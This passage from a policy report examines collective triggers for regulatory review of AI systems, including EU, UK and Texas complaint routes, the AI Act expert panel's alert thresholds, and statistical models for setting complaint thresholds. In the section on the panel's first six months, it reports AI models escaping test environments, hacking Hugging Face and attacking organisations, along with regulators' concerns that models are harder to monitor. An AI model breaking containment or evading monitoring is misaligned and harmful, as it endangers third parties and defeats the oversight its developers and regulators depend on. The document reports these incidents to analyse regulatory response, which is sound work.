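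Each EU country approves its own organisations to sue on consumers' behalf. To sue in another EU country, an organisation must be a nonprofit, be independent of business interests and have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months. Countries therefore vet the organisation in advance instead of counting signatures, as a petition system would. To get an order stopping a practice, the organisation doesn't need to name any consumers or prove that anyone lost money. A country can require the organisation to contact the company first, but it can sue if the company hasn't stopped within two weeks.

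Some countries also require a minimum number of affected people. In Germany, an organisation that seeks compensation must plausibly show that the case could affect the claims of at least 50 consumers. The consumers don't have to sign anything first, and they can register until three weeks after the hearing closes. This suits people who don't know one another, because publicity about the case helps the organisation find them. An AI trigger could likewise accept good evidence that a fault affects 50 people, instead of requiring 50 signatures.

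A court must rule on an admissible case, whereas a regulator does not have to rule on an Article 85 complaint. But the organisation that sues bears the cost and the risk of losing. A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an urgent order to stop Meta's AI training, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on May 23, 2025. The court's preliminary view was that the training was lawful, and Meta began it four days later.

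The directive also protects only consumers in their dealings with traders. It would leave out two of the groups most exposed to automated decisions: benefits claimants, because a benefits agency is not normally a trader, and job applicants, who are not normally consumers.

### What platform workers' representatives can demand

Software often manages people who deliver food or drive passengers through an app. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which countries had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, gives these people's representatives several rights over that software.

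The company must tell representatives which automated systems it uses, what those systems decide and which factors matter most. It must do so before it introduces or changes a system, and whenever the representatives ask. It must also consult them about new systems and substantial changes. They can bring an expert of their choice. If the company has more than 250 workers in that country, it pays for the expert, whereas Texas water customers who force a hearing get no such funding.

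At least every two years, the company must evaluate how its automated systems' decisions affect workers, involve the representatives and share the results with them. If it finds a high risk of discrimination at work or a breach of workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it. The law schedules this review, so nobody has to collect signatures for it. The review resembles the automatic hearings for large Texas water companies, except that here the company reviews itself.

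Workers can get individual decisions, such as account suspensions, reviewed more quickly. A worker, or a representative acting for the worker, can ask the company for a review, and the company must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that's impossible, pay compensation.

These rights are the most detailed in European law on automated decisions, but workers without a union or other representatives will struggle to use the collective ones. Representatives of self-employed couriers also have fewer rights than employees' representatives. In a country that has missed the December deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until the country passes a law implementing it.

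### Super-complaints in the United Kingdom

A super-complaint is a complaint by an approved organisation about a widespread problem, which a regulator must answer. The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 introduced super-complaints for consumer markets and gave regulators 90 days to answer. In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained that companies in five markets, including home insurance and broadband, were overcharging loyal customers by about £4 billion a year. The competition regulator answered that December and largely agreed. The financial regulator later banned insurers from quoting existing home and motor customers more than new ones, but the ban only took effect in January 2022, more than three years after the complaint.

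The Online Safety Act 2023 extended super-complaints to online services, including social media and search engines. An eligible organisation can complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, that a service's features or a company's conduct cause significant harm to the public or a particular group, or significant damage to freedom of expression. Those features could include an algorithm that recommends videos, but software that decides benefit claims would fall outside the Act.

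To qualify, an organisation must represent users or other members of the public and be independent of the companies that Ofcom regulates. It must also contribute as an expert to public debate about online safety, and Ofcom must have reason to expect that the organisation will follow its guidance on super-complaints. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organisation qualifies, and generally another 90 to answer the complaint. The procedure opened on December 31, 2025, so there is little experience of how it works, and it isn't clear whether Ofcom has answered a super-complaint yet.

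Ofcom can accept a complaint about a single service or company only if it considers the complaint particularly important or the number of people affected particularly large. This restriction would matter a great deal for AI because complaints will often concern a single system. The benefits software seriously harmed 3,000 people, but a national regulator might not consider that number particularly large.

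Super-complaints would suit people like the refused claimants, who can't easily find one another, because a charity that sees many of them can notice the pattern. But the claimants can't start the process themselves, however many there are, so they depend on an eligible organisation taking an interest.

### The three-regulator rule for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires each country to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator, the lead regulator for online platforms. A platform mostly answers to the coordinator in the country where it has its main EU office, which for many American companies is Ireland. Coordinators elsewhere may suspect a breach that harms their own residents but lack the power to deal with it.

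Under Article 58, one coordinator can ask the home coordinator to assess a suspected breach. Three or more can instead take their suspicions to the European Board for Digital Services, which includes every country's coordinator, and the Board may then make the request. The home coordinator must take utmost account of either request and, within two months, report its assessment and any measures it plans. Neither option is available if the Commission is already investigating the same breach.

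The three-regulator rule is weaker than a true minority trigger because the Board decides by simple majority, so the other members can vote the request down. A single coordinator gets the same two-month deadline without a vote. Three coordinators mainly gain the Board's backing, which a reluctant regulator would find harder to ignore.

If the home coordinator misses the deadline, or the Board disagrees with its answer, the Board may refer the case to the Commission under Article 59. The Commission must assess it within two months and can ask the home coordinator to reconsider. This second step would be worth copying because it covers cases where a regulator answers on time but badly. The AI Act's four-month rule is similar to Article 58 but has no equivalent step.

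Three out of 27 coordinators is 11%, but each country counts once whatever its size. Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus, which together have fewer than 2.5 million people, could make a request to the Board, while Germany, with more than 80 million, would need two other countries to join it. Residents can't make a request themselves. They can complain to their own coordinator, which must assess the complaint and pass it to the home coordinator where appropriate, but no number of complaints obliges their coordinator to use Article 58.

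### Enforcement by the attorney general in Texas

Texas gives its residents less power over AI than over water bills. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation. The attorney general must provide an online complaint form, and a complaint allows but doesn't require the office to demand information from the company. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

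The law is also narrow. It mostly bans developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. Unequal results don't prove intent, and a system that refused 3,000 people by mistake would probably not violate the law. The attorney general doesn't have to examine an AI system however many people complain, whereas 1,000 Texans can force a hearing on a water company's rates.

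The table compares the main routes. Any deadline it gives is for a reply or a progress report, not for fixing the system.

| Route | Number required | Duty created | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint | One person or organisation | Authority takes it into account | None |
| AI Act request for a test | One public body that protects fundamental rights | Authority organises the test | A reasonable time |
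| AI Act request to the AI Office | One national authority | Office says whether it will act, with reasons if it won't | Four months |
| AI Act complaint about a model | One downstream provider | If proceedings follow, Commission hears the company before closing them | None |
| GDPR complaint | One person, or a nonprofit acting for them | Authority investigates as far as appropriate and reports back | Three months for news of progress |
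| EU representative action | One approved body (in Germany, compensation claims must potentially affect 50 consumers) | Court rules on the case | None fixed |
| Platform Work Directive review | One worker, or a representative | Company reviews the decision and replies in writing | Two weeks |
| UK online safety super-complaint | One eligible organisation | Ofcom answers | 30 days on eligibility, then generally 90 days |
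| Digital Services Act, direct request | One national coordinator | Home coordinator assesses the case and reports back | Two months |
| Digital Services Act, request through the Board | Three national coordinators and a Board majority | Home coordinator assesses the case and reports back | Two months |
| Texas AI law complaint | One consumer | None, though the attorney general may investigate | None |

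## How can the EU's panel of AI experts raise an alarm?

Under the AI Act, a scientific panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose AI models and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. An alert needs a majority of the panel, but a small minority can ask for a hearing and a third can seek information from a developer.

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia. They serve in a personal capacity and can't work for an AI provider.

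### Three, 20 and 31 members

The thresholds come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

| Step | Members needed out of 60 | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 3 (5%) | The panel's chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Request for information from a developer | 20 (one third) | The AI Office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
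| Qualified alert | 31 (a majority) | The AI Office takes measures or closes the alert |

Hearings let the panel gather evidence from companies, researchers and others with an interest in the subject. Three members can ask for a hearing, but the chair can refuse. If a hearing takes place, the Commission must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions.

Obtaining information from a developer is harder. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can request it, and the Commission chooses rapporteurs after consulting the chair. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation doesn't guarantee them a rapporteur. An alert could therefore have 20 supporters but no one entitled to request information from the developer.

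The rapporteur must show that the panel can't do its task without the information and that it is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking account of the developer's trade secrets, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to issue.

Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two contributors, may read the documents the developer hands over. If an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes it needed would come from members who hadn't read them. Those members would depend on whatever account the rapporteur could give under the confidentiality rules.

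### How silence could count

An alert needs the support of 31 members, a majority of the whole panel, however many vote. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, as Vermeule pointed out about legislatures. If 50 members vote, 31 is 62% of them. If only 40 vote, it is 77.5%, more than the two-thirds that many constitutions require for an amendment. If 30 or fewer vote, the alert fails even if they all support it.

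Turnout may well be low, since the members have other jobs. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid.

The panel's rules of procedure could count a member's silence as support for an alert rather than, in effect, a vote against it. The regulation requires the rules to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", which treats members who don't reply to a proposal by a deadline as agreeing to it. Suppose 22 members support an alert, eight object and 30 don't reply. On an ordinary count the alert is nine votes short, but if silence counts as consent it has 52 votes.

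However, in many organisations a single objection ends a silence procedure. Under such a rule, one opponent could send the alert back to an ordinary vote, where it would again need 31 votes. It's also doubtful whether the panel could use silence for alerts at all, because the regulation requires "a decision by at least a simple majority" and a developer's lawyers might argue that not replying isn't a decision.

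The panel adopts its rules by majority, but the secretariat has to propose and agree to them. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The AI Office also receives the panel's alerts, so it has a say in the rules for voting on them.

The Commission must publish the panel's rules of procedure, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Its page about the panel, last updated on November 5, 2026, has the members' names and declarations but not the rules. Two other bodies set up under the Act approved theirs later that month, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until the Commission publishes the panel's rules, outsiders can't tell whether a member who doesn't answer an email helps or blocks an alert.

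### What happens to an alert

Under Article 90 of the Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the panel can send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties for such models. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), the law presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

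"Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of proof, suited to starting a review. But the scope is narrow. Faulty software at a national benefits agency would hardly qualify, even if it used a general-purpose model, unless the same fault threatened people across the EU.

The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Members can include evidence they gathered themselves. They send the alert through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks to process it.

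The two weeks start only on the day the alert is complete. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. The regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can do this, so a reluctant office could keep an alert open for months without missing a deadline.

Once the alert is complete, the Office must either launch measures or close it. Before launching any, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The available measures are serious:

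- The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
- It can evaluate the model, and may appoint members of the panel to do so.
- It can ask the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as a Commission spokesman put it in September 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

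An alert from 31 experts can only force the European Commission to decide whether to act, because Article 90 says that the Commission "may" use its powers. Recital 163, an explanatory passage in the Act, sounds more certain when it describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital can't override an article.

The Office doesn't have to explain a decision to close an alert, either to the panel or to the public. This is odd, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information or, under the July amendments, a national authority's request for an assessment. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked for a published summary of each decision on an alert, but the final regulation doesn't require one.

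### The panel's first six months

The panel's first big case came from disclosures by AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026), a German news agency report, shows that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies by October 9.

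On that day the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed models escaping their developers' control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Virkkunen told the panel that the Office had sent its first requests to the developers of the most advanced models worldwide. One of the topics was security, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

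The panel has since contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

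The Commission doesn't say whether 20 members formally authorised these questions. The AI Office may have invited the questions, in which case the panel influenced an inquiry without having to meet any of its thresholds.

The panel met in person for the first time on November 23, almost six months after its members were appointed. The Office briefed members on its enforcement work and asked them to suggest topics for the panel. They then discussed the scope of the panel's initial work on cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, among other subjects.

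By December 6 the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information". People familiar with the matter said formal investigations could open in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

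The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act, which exempts research, applies to models that escape during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An alert about the same incidents would face the same dispute, however many members supported it.

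There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. Neither the Commission's account of the November meeting nor its page about the panel mentions one. The panel could have issued an alert that wasn't published, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but not its alerts. The Future of Life Institute had proposed publishing alerts with the names of models and developers removed.

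If the panel has issued no alert, that is only a weak criticism of it, because the companies had disclosed the incidents and the Office was already asking questions. An alert would matter more if members knew of a danger that the Office had missed or preferred not to pursue, and no such case is publicly known.

### Should a minority of experts be able to send a warning?

The Commission says it requires a majority because of the "relevance and possible implications" of an alert for the developer. An alert can lead to an evaluation or even a recall, and news of the alert could damage the company's reputation before anyone had checked the facts. Requiring a majority also limits the number of alerts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If any ten experts could demand a decision within two weeks,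 the unit might spend much of its time on disagreements within the panel.

The European Commission's *Draft implementing regulation* (October 2024) required a qualified majority for an alert. The Future of Life Institute objected that this threshold was unnecessarily high because an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. It warned that the panel could become deadlocked and that the Office might miss important evidence. The final regulation requires only a simple majority.

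The same argument supports going below a majority, though the institute didn't propose that. An alert leaves the outcome to the AI Office, so a minority that sent one would only force the Office to decide, which is the kind of submajority rule Vermeule defended. The Commission's concern for developers also fits poorly with its other thresholds. Twenty members can start a request that makes a company hand over internal documents, while an alert by itself doesn't require the company to do anything. The AI Office can stop either from going further.

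Expertise is a better reason to let a minority send warnings. The Commission lists eight areas that the members cover, including cyberattacks, companies' own security and the measurement of computing power. If the 60 members were spread evenly, each area would have seven or eight specialists. If all the specialists in one area saw a danger, they would still need at least 23 votes from members who know the subject less well. Many members probably know several areas, so fewer of those votes would be needed in practice, but the experts best placed to spot an unusual risk will usually be a minority.

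A few specialists' word may not be enough to act on, because people who study one danger may overestimate it and colleagues from other fields can catch weak reasoning. The AI Office can check a warning itself and ask the rest of the panel for advice, but only if the warning reaches it.

One compromise would keep the majority requirement for qualified alerts but let 20 members send a lesser warning, which the Office would have to answer in writing. Developers might then wrongly cite the 40 members who hadn't signed to suggest that a model was safe, even though some of them might never have looked at the evidence.

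Members can already raise concerns with AI Office staff at meetings, but the staff don't have to reply. A member who has read a developer's confidential safety records and can't persuade 30 colleagues has no formal way to make the Office respond. Members also have less freedom than other critics to go public. A refused benefit claimant can take the refusal letter to a newspaper, but panel members sign a confidentiality declaration covering what they learn through the panel's work.

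## How high should the threshold be?

If the threshold is too low, routine complaints will trigger reviews of systems that work properly, and if it is too high, a real fault won't attract enough complaints to trigger one. A regulator that can estimate how often people complain can calculate both risks before choosing a threshold.

### A worked example

An AI system decides 50,000 cases a year. When it works properly, 0.1% of people complain anyway, perhaps because they misread the decision or think the rules are unfair. The regulator should then expect 50 complaints. Now suppose a fault wrongly harms 1,000 people, and 5% of them complain. The expected total is:

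- 1,000 × 5% = 50 complaints from the people the fault harmed
- 49,000 × 0.1% = 49 complaints from everyone else
- 50 + 49 = 99 complaints altogether

Actual totals will vary around these averages. If each person is unlikely to complain and decides independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly k complaints is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!.

With a threshold of 75, the false alarm rate is the sum of these probabilities for k from 75 upwards, with λ = 50. That is 0.06%, or about one fault-free year in 1,700. The chance of missing the fault is the sum for k from 0 to 74, with λ = 99. That is 0.5%, or about one in 190. So 75 separates the two situations very well, as long as the assumptions hold.

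| Threshold | Review starts with no fault | Fault missed if 5% of those harmed complain | Fault missed if 1% complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.2% | 0.001% | 53% |
| 65 | 2.4% | 0.01% | 77% |
| 70 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 75 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| 80 | 0.006% | 2.2% | 99.5% |
| 500 | Practically never | Practically always | Practically always |

The last row sets the threshold at 1% of all cases, or 500 complaints. The total would reach 500 only if 45% of the people the fault harmed complained.

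The count also needs a time limit. At 50 complaints a year, a total that never resets would pass 75 after 18 months even without any fault.

### How many people complain?

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of the people harmed complain. If only 1% do, the expected total is 10 + 49 = 59, and a threshold of 75 catches the fault about 2.5% of the time. The threshold has an even chance of catching the fault when 2.6% complain, and a 95% chance when just over 4% do.

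Real complaint rates vary widely. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. Insurers there issued final denials for about 85 million in-network claims, and consumers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. The rate in Medicare Advantage was 11.5%. The fault would add about three complaints to the yearly total at a complaint rate of 0.3%, and 115 at a rate of 11.5%.

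KFF, a health policy research group, cites a 2023 survey in which one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. But many insurance denials are correct, and an appeal takes more work than a signature. Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, reports that eight in ten people who had a problem with goods or services took some action. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people would sign a petition against an AI system. The share probably falls somewhere in between, but that range is too wide to settle on a threshold.

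The background rate of complaints matters just as much. If 0.15% of people complain about a system that works properly, the regulator should expect 75 complaints a year, and the threshold of 75 would trigger a needless review about every other year. A new system has no complaint record, so a regulator might have to estimate the rate from similar systems and correct it later.

### Fixed numbers and percentages

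A threshold of 75 complaints is 0.15% of 50,000 cases. A law could set the threshold as a number or a percentage, but the two give very different results for systems of other sizes. The next table uses the same complaint rates and assumes the fault always harms 2% of people.

| Cases a year | Expected complaints, no fault | Expected complaints, fault | 0.15% threshold | False alarm | Fault missed |
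|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 9.9 | 8 | 13% | 23% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 99 | 75 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 500 | 990 | 750 | Practically never | Practically never |

The smallest system would never reach a fixed threshold of 75, while the largest would pass it every year even if it had no fault. The percentage threshold adjusts for size but is still unreliable for the smallest system, where a few chance complaints change the percentage a lot.

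Random variation grows only with the square root of the expected count, so as a system gets bigger, the best threshold rises as a number of complaints but falls as a percentage. In the main example, the threshold of 75 is the background count of 50 plus about 3.5 times its square root. The same formula gives 13 complaints (0.26%) for the smallest system and 579 (0.12%) for the largest.

Rules that take the lesser of two numbers, such as the Texas formula for water rates, apply a percentage to small groups and a fixed cap to large ones. With "0.15% or 75, whichever is fewer", the largest system would face a review every year. That could be sensible for a system that decides half a million cases, but it would be more honest to schedule the review than to require signatures. A minimum number of signatures raises the threshold for small organisations, which protects them from reviews that two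 or three people could otherwise start.

No formula for the threshold can work well for the smallest system. A threshold of 13 would miss the fault 80% of the time. But if ten agencies each decide 5,000 cases with the same software, a regulator could add their complaints together and get the same figures as for one system with 50,000 cases. For this to work, the law would have to count complaints by software product as well as by agency.

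### Counting within a subgroup

Faults often affect one kind of person. Suppose the 1,000 people harmed by the fault all belong to a group of 2,000 who work irregular hours, and only 1% of those harmed complain. The expected total is still 59 complaints, so a threshold of 75 would almost certainly miss the fault. But the expected number of complaints from the group rises from 2 to 11. A threshold of eight complaints from this group would catch the fault 86% of the time and give a false alarm about 0.1% of the time.

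But a regulator who looks at many groups has more chances of a false alarm. If the 50,000 people fall into 25 groups of 2,000, the chance that at least one group reaches eight complaints when there is no fault is 2.7%. Raising the threshold to nine lowers that to 0.6%, and the regulator would still catch the fault 77% of the time.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* turns this idea into a formal test that compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of the people affected. In the example, irregular workers are 4% of the cases but would make 19% of the complaints. The test can run continuously as reports arrive, and it becomes stricter as the number of groups grows.

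It also accounts for some groups reporting harm more readily than others. Suppose people in any group are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm they suffer, and one group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population. Then that group's members suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The 1.25 is an assumption, because nobody can tell from reports alone how many people were harmed but didn't report it.

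The researchers replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination, and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. Depending on the settings, the method picked out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612. The boys took longer partly because the youngest of them could not get the vaccine until May 2021. These are small numbers for a national programme, but the researchers knew which reports to select because doctors had already noticed myocarditis. A regulator facing an unfamiliar AI fault might not know what to look for.

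The regulator also has to know how many people are in each group. Agencies usually record age and sex but may not record irregular hours. Consumer Scotland notes that the people most likely to suffer harm are often the least likely to act on it, so the groups that most need this method may complain the least. Comparing shares also can't detect a fault that harms every group equally, so a regulator would still need an overall threshold.

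### When complaints are not independent

The Poisson figures are correct only if one person's complaint has no effect on anyone else's, but people talk to each other and read the news. Suppose that in one year out of 20, a story about AI doubles the expected number of complaints about a system with no fault. The expected total in that year is 100, so the actual total almost always passes 75. The overall false alarm rate rises from 0.06% to about 5%.

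Organised groups also make a threshold much less reliable than it is when people complain independently. If each organiser brings nine friends, complaints arrive in batches of ten, and 50 complaints are only five independent events. Reaching 75 then takes eight batches, which happens by chance 13% of the time. The risk of missing the fault also rises, from 0.5% to 23%.

Publicity can also make the test more accurate. If a news report explains the fault and raises the complaint rate from 1% to 5% among the people the fault harmed, without affecting anyone else's, the chance of detection rises from 2.5% to 99.5%. A rule that discounted complaints made after press coverage would discard some of the best evidence.

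Dai and colleagues worry about "review bombing", in which an online crowd floods a product with hostile ratings. They also worry about the opposite problem, that people may not report because they don't know they can or find it too much trouble. One remedy they mention is verifying a subset of the reports. In the example, about half of the 99 complaints come from people the fault harmed. If a regulator checked 20 at random, it would expect to find about ten wrong decisions, probably with the same cause. If the complaints came from a baseless campaign, it would find few or none. Checking a sample would also help against false identities.

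### What a review costs

A review is worth opening if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. If R is the cost of the review and H is the harm it prevents when there is a fault, the condition is:

probability of a fault, given k complaints × H > R

Suppose 5% of systems like this have such a fault in a given year, so the odds before anyone complains are 5 to 95. After a year with k complaints, the regulator uses Bayes' rule to update those odds, multiplying them by (99 ÷ 50)^k × e^(−49). Each additional complaint nearly doubles the odds. The probability of a fault is 6% at 72 complaints, 11% at 73, 33% at 75 and 94% at 80.

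If a review costs $100,000 and could prevent $1 million of harm, it is worth doing once the probability of preventing that harm passes 10%, which takes 73 complaints. If it could prevent $10 million, the probability only has to pass 1%, which takes 70. Each complaint nearly doubles the odds, so halving the cost of a review or doubling the harm it could prevent lowers the best threshold by only about one complaint. Disagreements among legislators about the value of a wrongly refused benefit would therefore have little effect on the threshold.

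The complaint rate makes a bigger difference. If only 1% of the people harmed complain, each additional complaint multiplies the odds of a fault by just 1.18. With $1 million at stake, the best threshold falls to 59 complaints, which still misses nearly half of all faults and gives a false alarm in 12% of fault-free years. With $10 million at stake, it falls to 45, fewer complaints than a working system attracts in an average year. At that point complaints provide very little information, and the regulator should inspect the system routinely instead.

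A review often can't repair harm that has already happened, though this calculation assumes it can. When it can't, delay leaves more people permanently harmed. If the fault harms people at a steady rate through the year, complaints take about nine months to reach 75, and by then roughly 760 people have been harmed. Lowering the threshold by one complaint would start the review slightly earlier and spare about ten people. If each of those people would otherwise have suffered a permanent loss worth $1,000, the best threshold in the $1 million case falls from 73 to about 66.

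If a review suspends the system, R must also include the harm to everyone whose decision is delayed. If R exceeds H, no threshold makes the review worthwhile, even if the fault is certain.

### Will enough people sign?

So far we have assumed that people complain at a fixed rate, but a potential signer may leave the work to others. A review benefits everyone the fault harmed, but only the signers spend time signing. One signature makes a difference only if exactly 74 other people sign. In the example, the chance of that when the fault is present is about one in 690. If a review would be worth $500 to a claimant, signing is worth about 73 cents, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody signs.

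*Slacktivism* (Ginzburg, 2019) models this problem for official online petitions, such as those the British parliament considers for debate at 100,000 signatures. Each citizen has some private idea of whether the legislature will agree to the petition, and signing takes a little effort. In one of the model's two stable outcomes, nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. In the other, the petition gets somewhat more signatures than it needs, provided the legislature is going to agree to it.

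In the successful outcome, a higher threshold draws more signers, because people sign in the numbers they think the petition needs. The threshold doesn't affect which petitions succeed, and a high one only wastes more people's time. Ginzburg concludes that lower thresholds are better for society. However, the argument requires the burden of signing to be very small, and it doesn't explain how people come to expect success in the first place. It also assumes that they sign without seeing how many others already have, although most petition sites display the total. Among people who don't know one another, there is a real danger that nobody will sign, and a high threshold probably increases it.

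The model's prediction doesn't contradict the German finding that lower signature requirements lead to more petitions, because that study counted petitions, while the model predicts how many people sign each one. The model also doesn't account for people signing because they are angry or want an answer.

### Petitions as information

A petition can also persuade an official who is free to ignore it. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, examines when such an official can learn anything from the number of signatures. In the model, each citizen has a small piece of evidence about whether a policy is bad, and the official is more reluctant to change the policy than the citizens are. If each person's evidence is too weak, the official learns nothing from the petition, no matter how many people could sign it.

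A citizen's signature matters only if nearly enough others have signed to convince a reluctant official. That much evidence would also convince a citizen whose own experience was fine, since one good experience is weak evidence by comparison, so they sign too. But then people sign whatever their experience was, the total gives no information about the policy, and the official is right to disregard it.

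The difficulty disappears if the official commits in advance to act once a petition reaches a set number of signatures. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020) point out in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* that a petition then works like an election, and a large enough group will generally get the answer right. This is an argument for mandatory triggers over discretionary ones, though a trigger commits the regulator only to a review.

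*Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy-Making* (Heese, 2026) finds that an official can learn the truth from a group's vote even with only a limited commitment to follow it. In the model, the group votes yes or no, and the result permits or rules out certain options, possibly just one, but leaves the final choice to the official. A trigger leaves the regulator freer than these votes leave the official, because the regulator can review a system and then change nothing, so the finding may not fully apply to triggers.

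Heese also describes what happens when the cutoff is too high. Suppose an official may take strong action only if more than 85% of people vote for it but, given the evidence, only about 60% ever will. The official can tell from the 60% that strong action is right, but the rule forbids it. A threshold of 500 could cause a similar problem in the worked example, because the regulator would see complaints nearly double from 50 to 99 and have no duty to act. An AI law should therefore let the regulator open a review even when complaints are below the threshold.

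Battaglini and colleagues tested the theory with volunteers in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. People's protests reflected their own evidence more than the theory predicted. But when their interests differed sharply from the policy maker's, the protests became less informative and the policy maker responded to them less. Letting people share evidence in groups before deciding whether to protest made the protests more informative again.

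If each person's hunch about a fault is right 60% of the time, the majority view of nine people who pool their hunches is right 73% of the time. This complicates the earlier warning about batches. Ten claimants who compare their refusal letters and sign together haven't made ten independent complaints, but their joint complaint may be better evidence than complaints from ten strangers who each clicked a link.

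### Holding back for fear of losing

Some people who want a question examined will oppose a review because they expect a bad result. Palmer and colleagues model how often this could happen on the US Supreme Court, where hearing a case takes four votes but deciding it takes five.

Suppose four Supreme Court justices want to hear a case, three to uphold the ruling and one to overturn it. Four of the other five would also uphold it if they had to decide. The justice who wants to overturn the ruling can see that they would lose, so they vote against review, leaving only three of the four votes needed to hear the case. The ruling stands, but the Court has not endorsed it for the whole country.

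Palmer and colleagues assume that a justice sees no point in hearing a case 75% of the time, wants it heard regardless of the result 1% of the time, and otherwise cares mainly about winning. A justice could block a case in this way 12.7% of the time under the rule of four, compared with 25.1% under a rule of two and 4.3% under a rule of five. They conclude that a majority rule would prevent such blocking better than the rule of four.

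Much of that drop is because so few cases would get five votes in the first place. In the model, each justice wants to hear a case 25% of the time, so at least two do in 70% of cases, at least four in 17% and at least five in 5%. Among cases that would otherwise be heard, the share open to blocking rises from about 36% under a rule of two to 77% under a rule of four and 88% under a rule of five. On this measure, a low threshold protects a minority better, because the minority can more often lose a vote and still have enough.

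Justices seem to use few of these opportunities to block a case. An earlier study that Palmer and colleagues cite found 18 possible instances among 1,891 cases in the 1982 term.

The model suits small bodies, such as a panel of experts or a group of regulators. Among thousands of potential signers, one person who holds back makes no difference, but an organisation that holds back might. A charity could decline to support a petition because it fears that a finding that the system was lawful would weaken its clients' individual appeals. The law could reduce this fear by stating that such a finding doesn't bind anyone's appeal.

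### Graded thresholds

A single threshold has to be high enough to justify a full review, so it misses faults that few people report. Graded thresholds avoid this by attaching a cheap response to a low number and stronger ones to higher numbers. The EU expert panel's three steps, from a hearing to an alert, follow a similar pattern. In the worked example, the grades might be:

| Complaints | What the regulator must do | Happens with no fault | Happens with the fault, 5% complain | Happens with the fault, 1% complain |
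|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Check 20 complaints at random and publish the result | 9.2% | Practically always | 47% |
| 75 | Examine the system | 0.06% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
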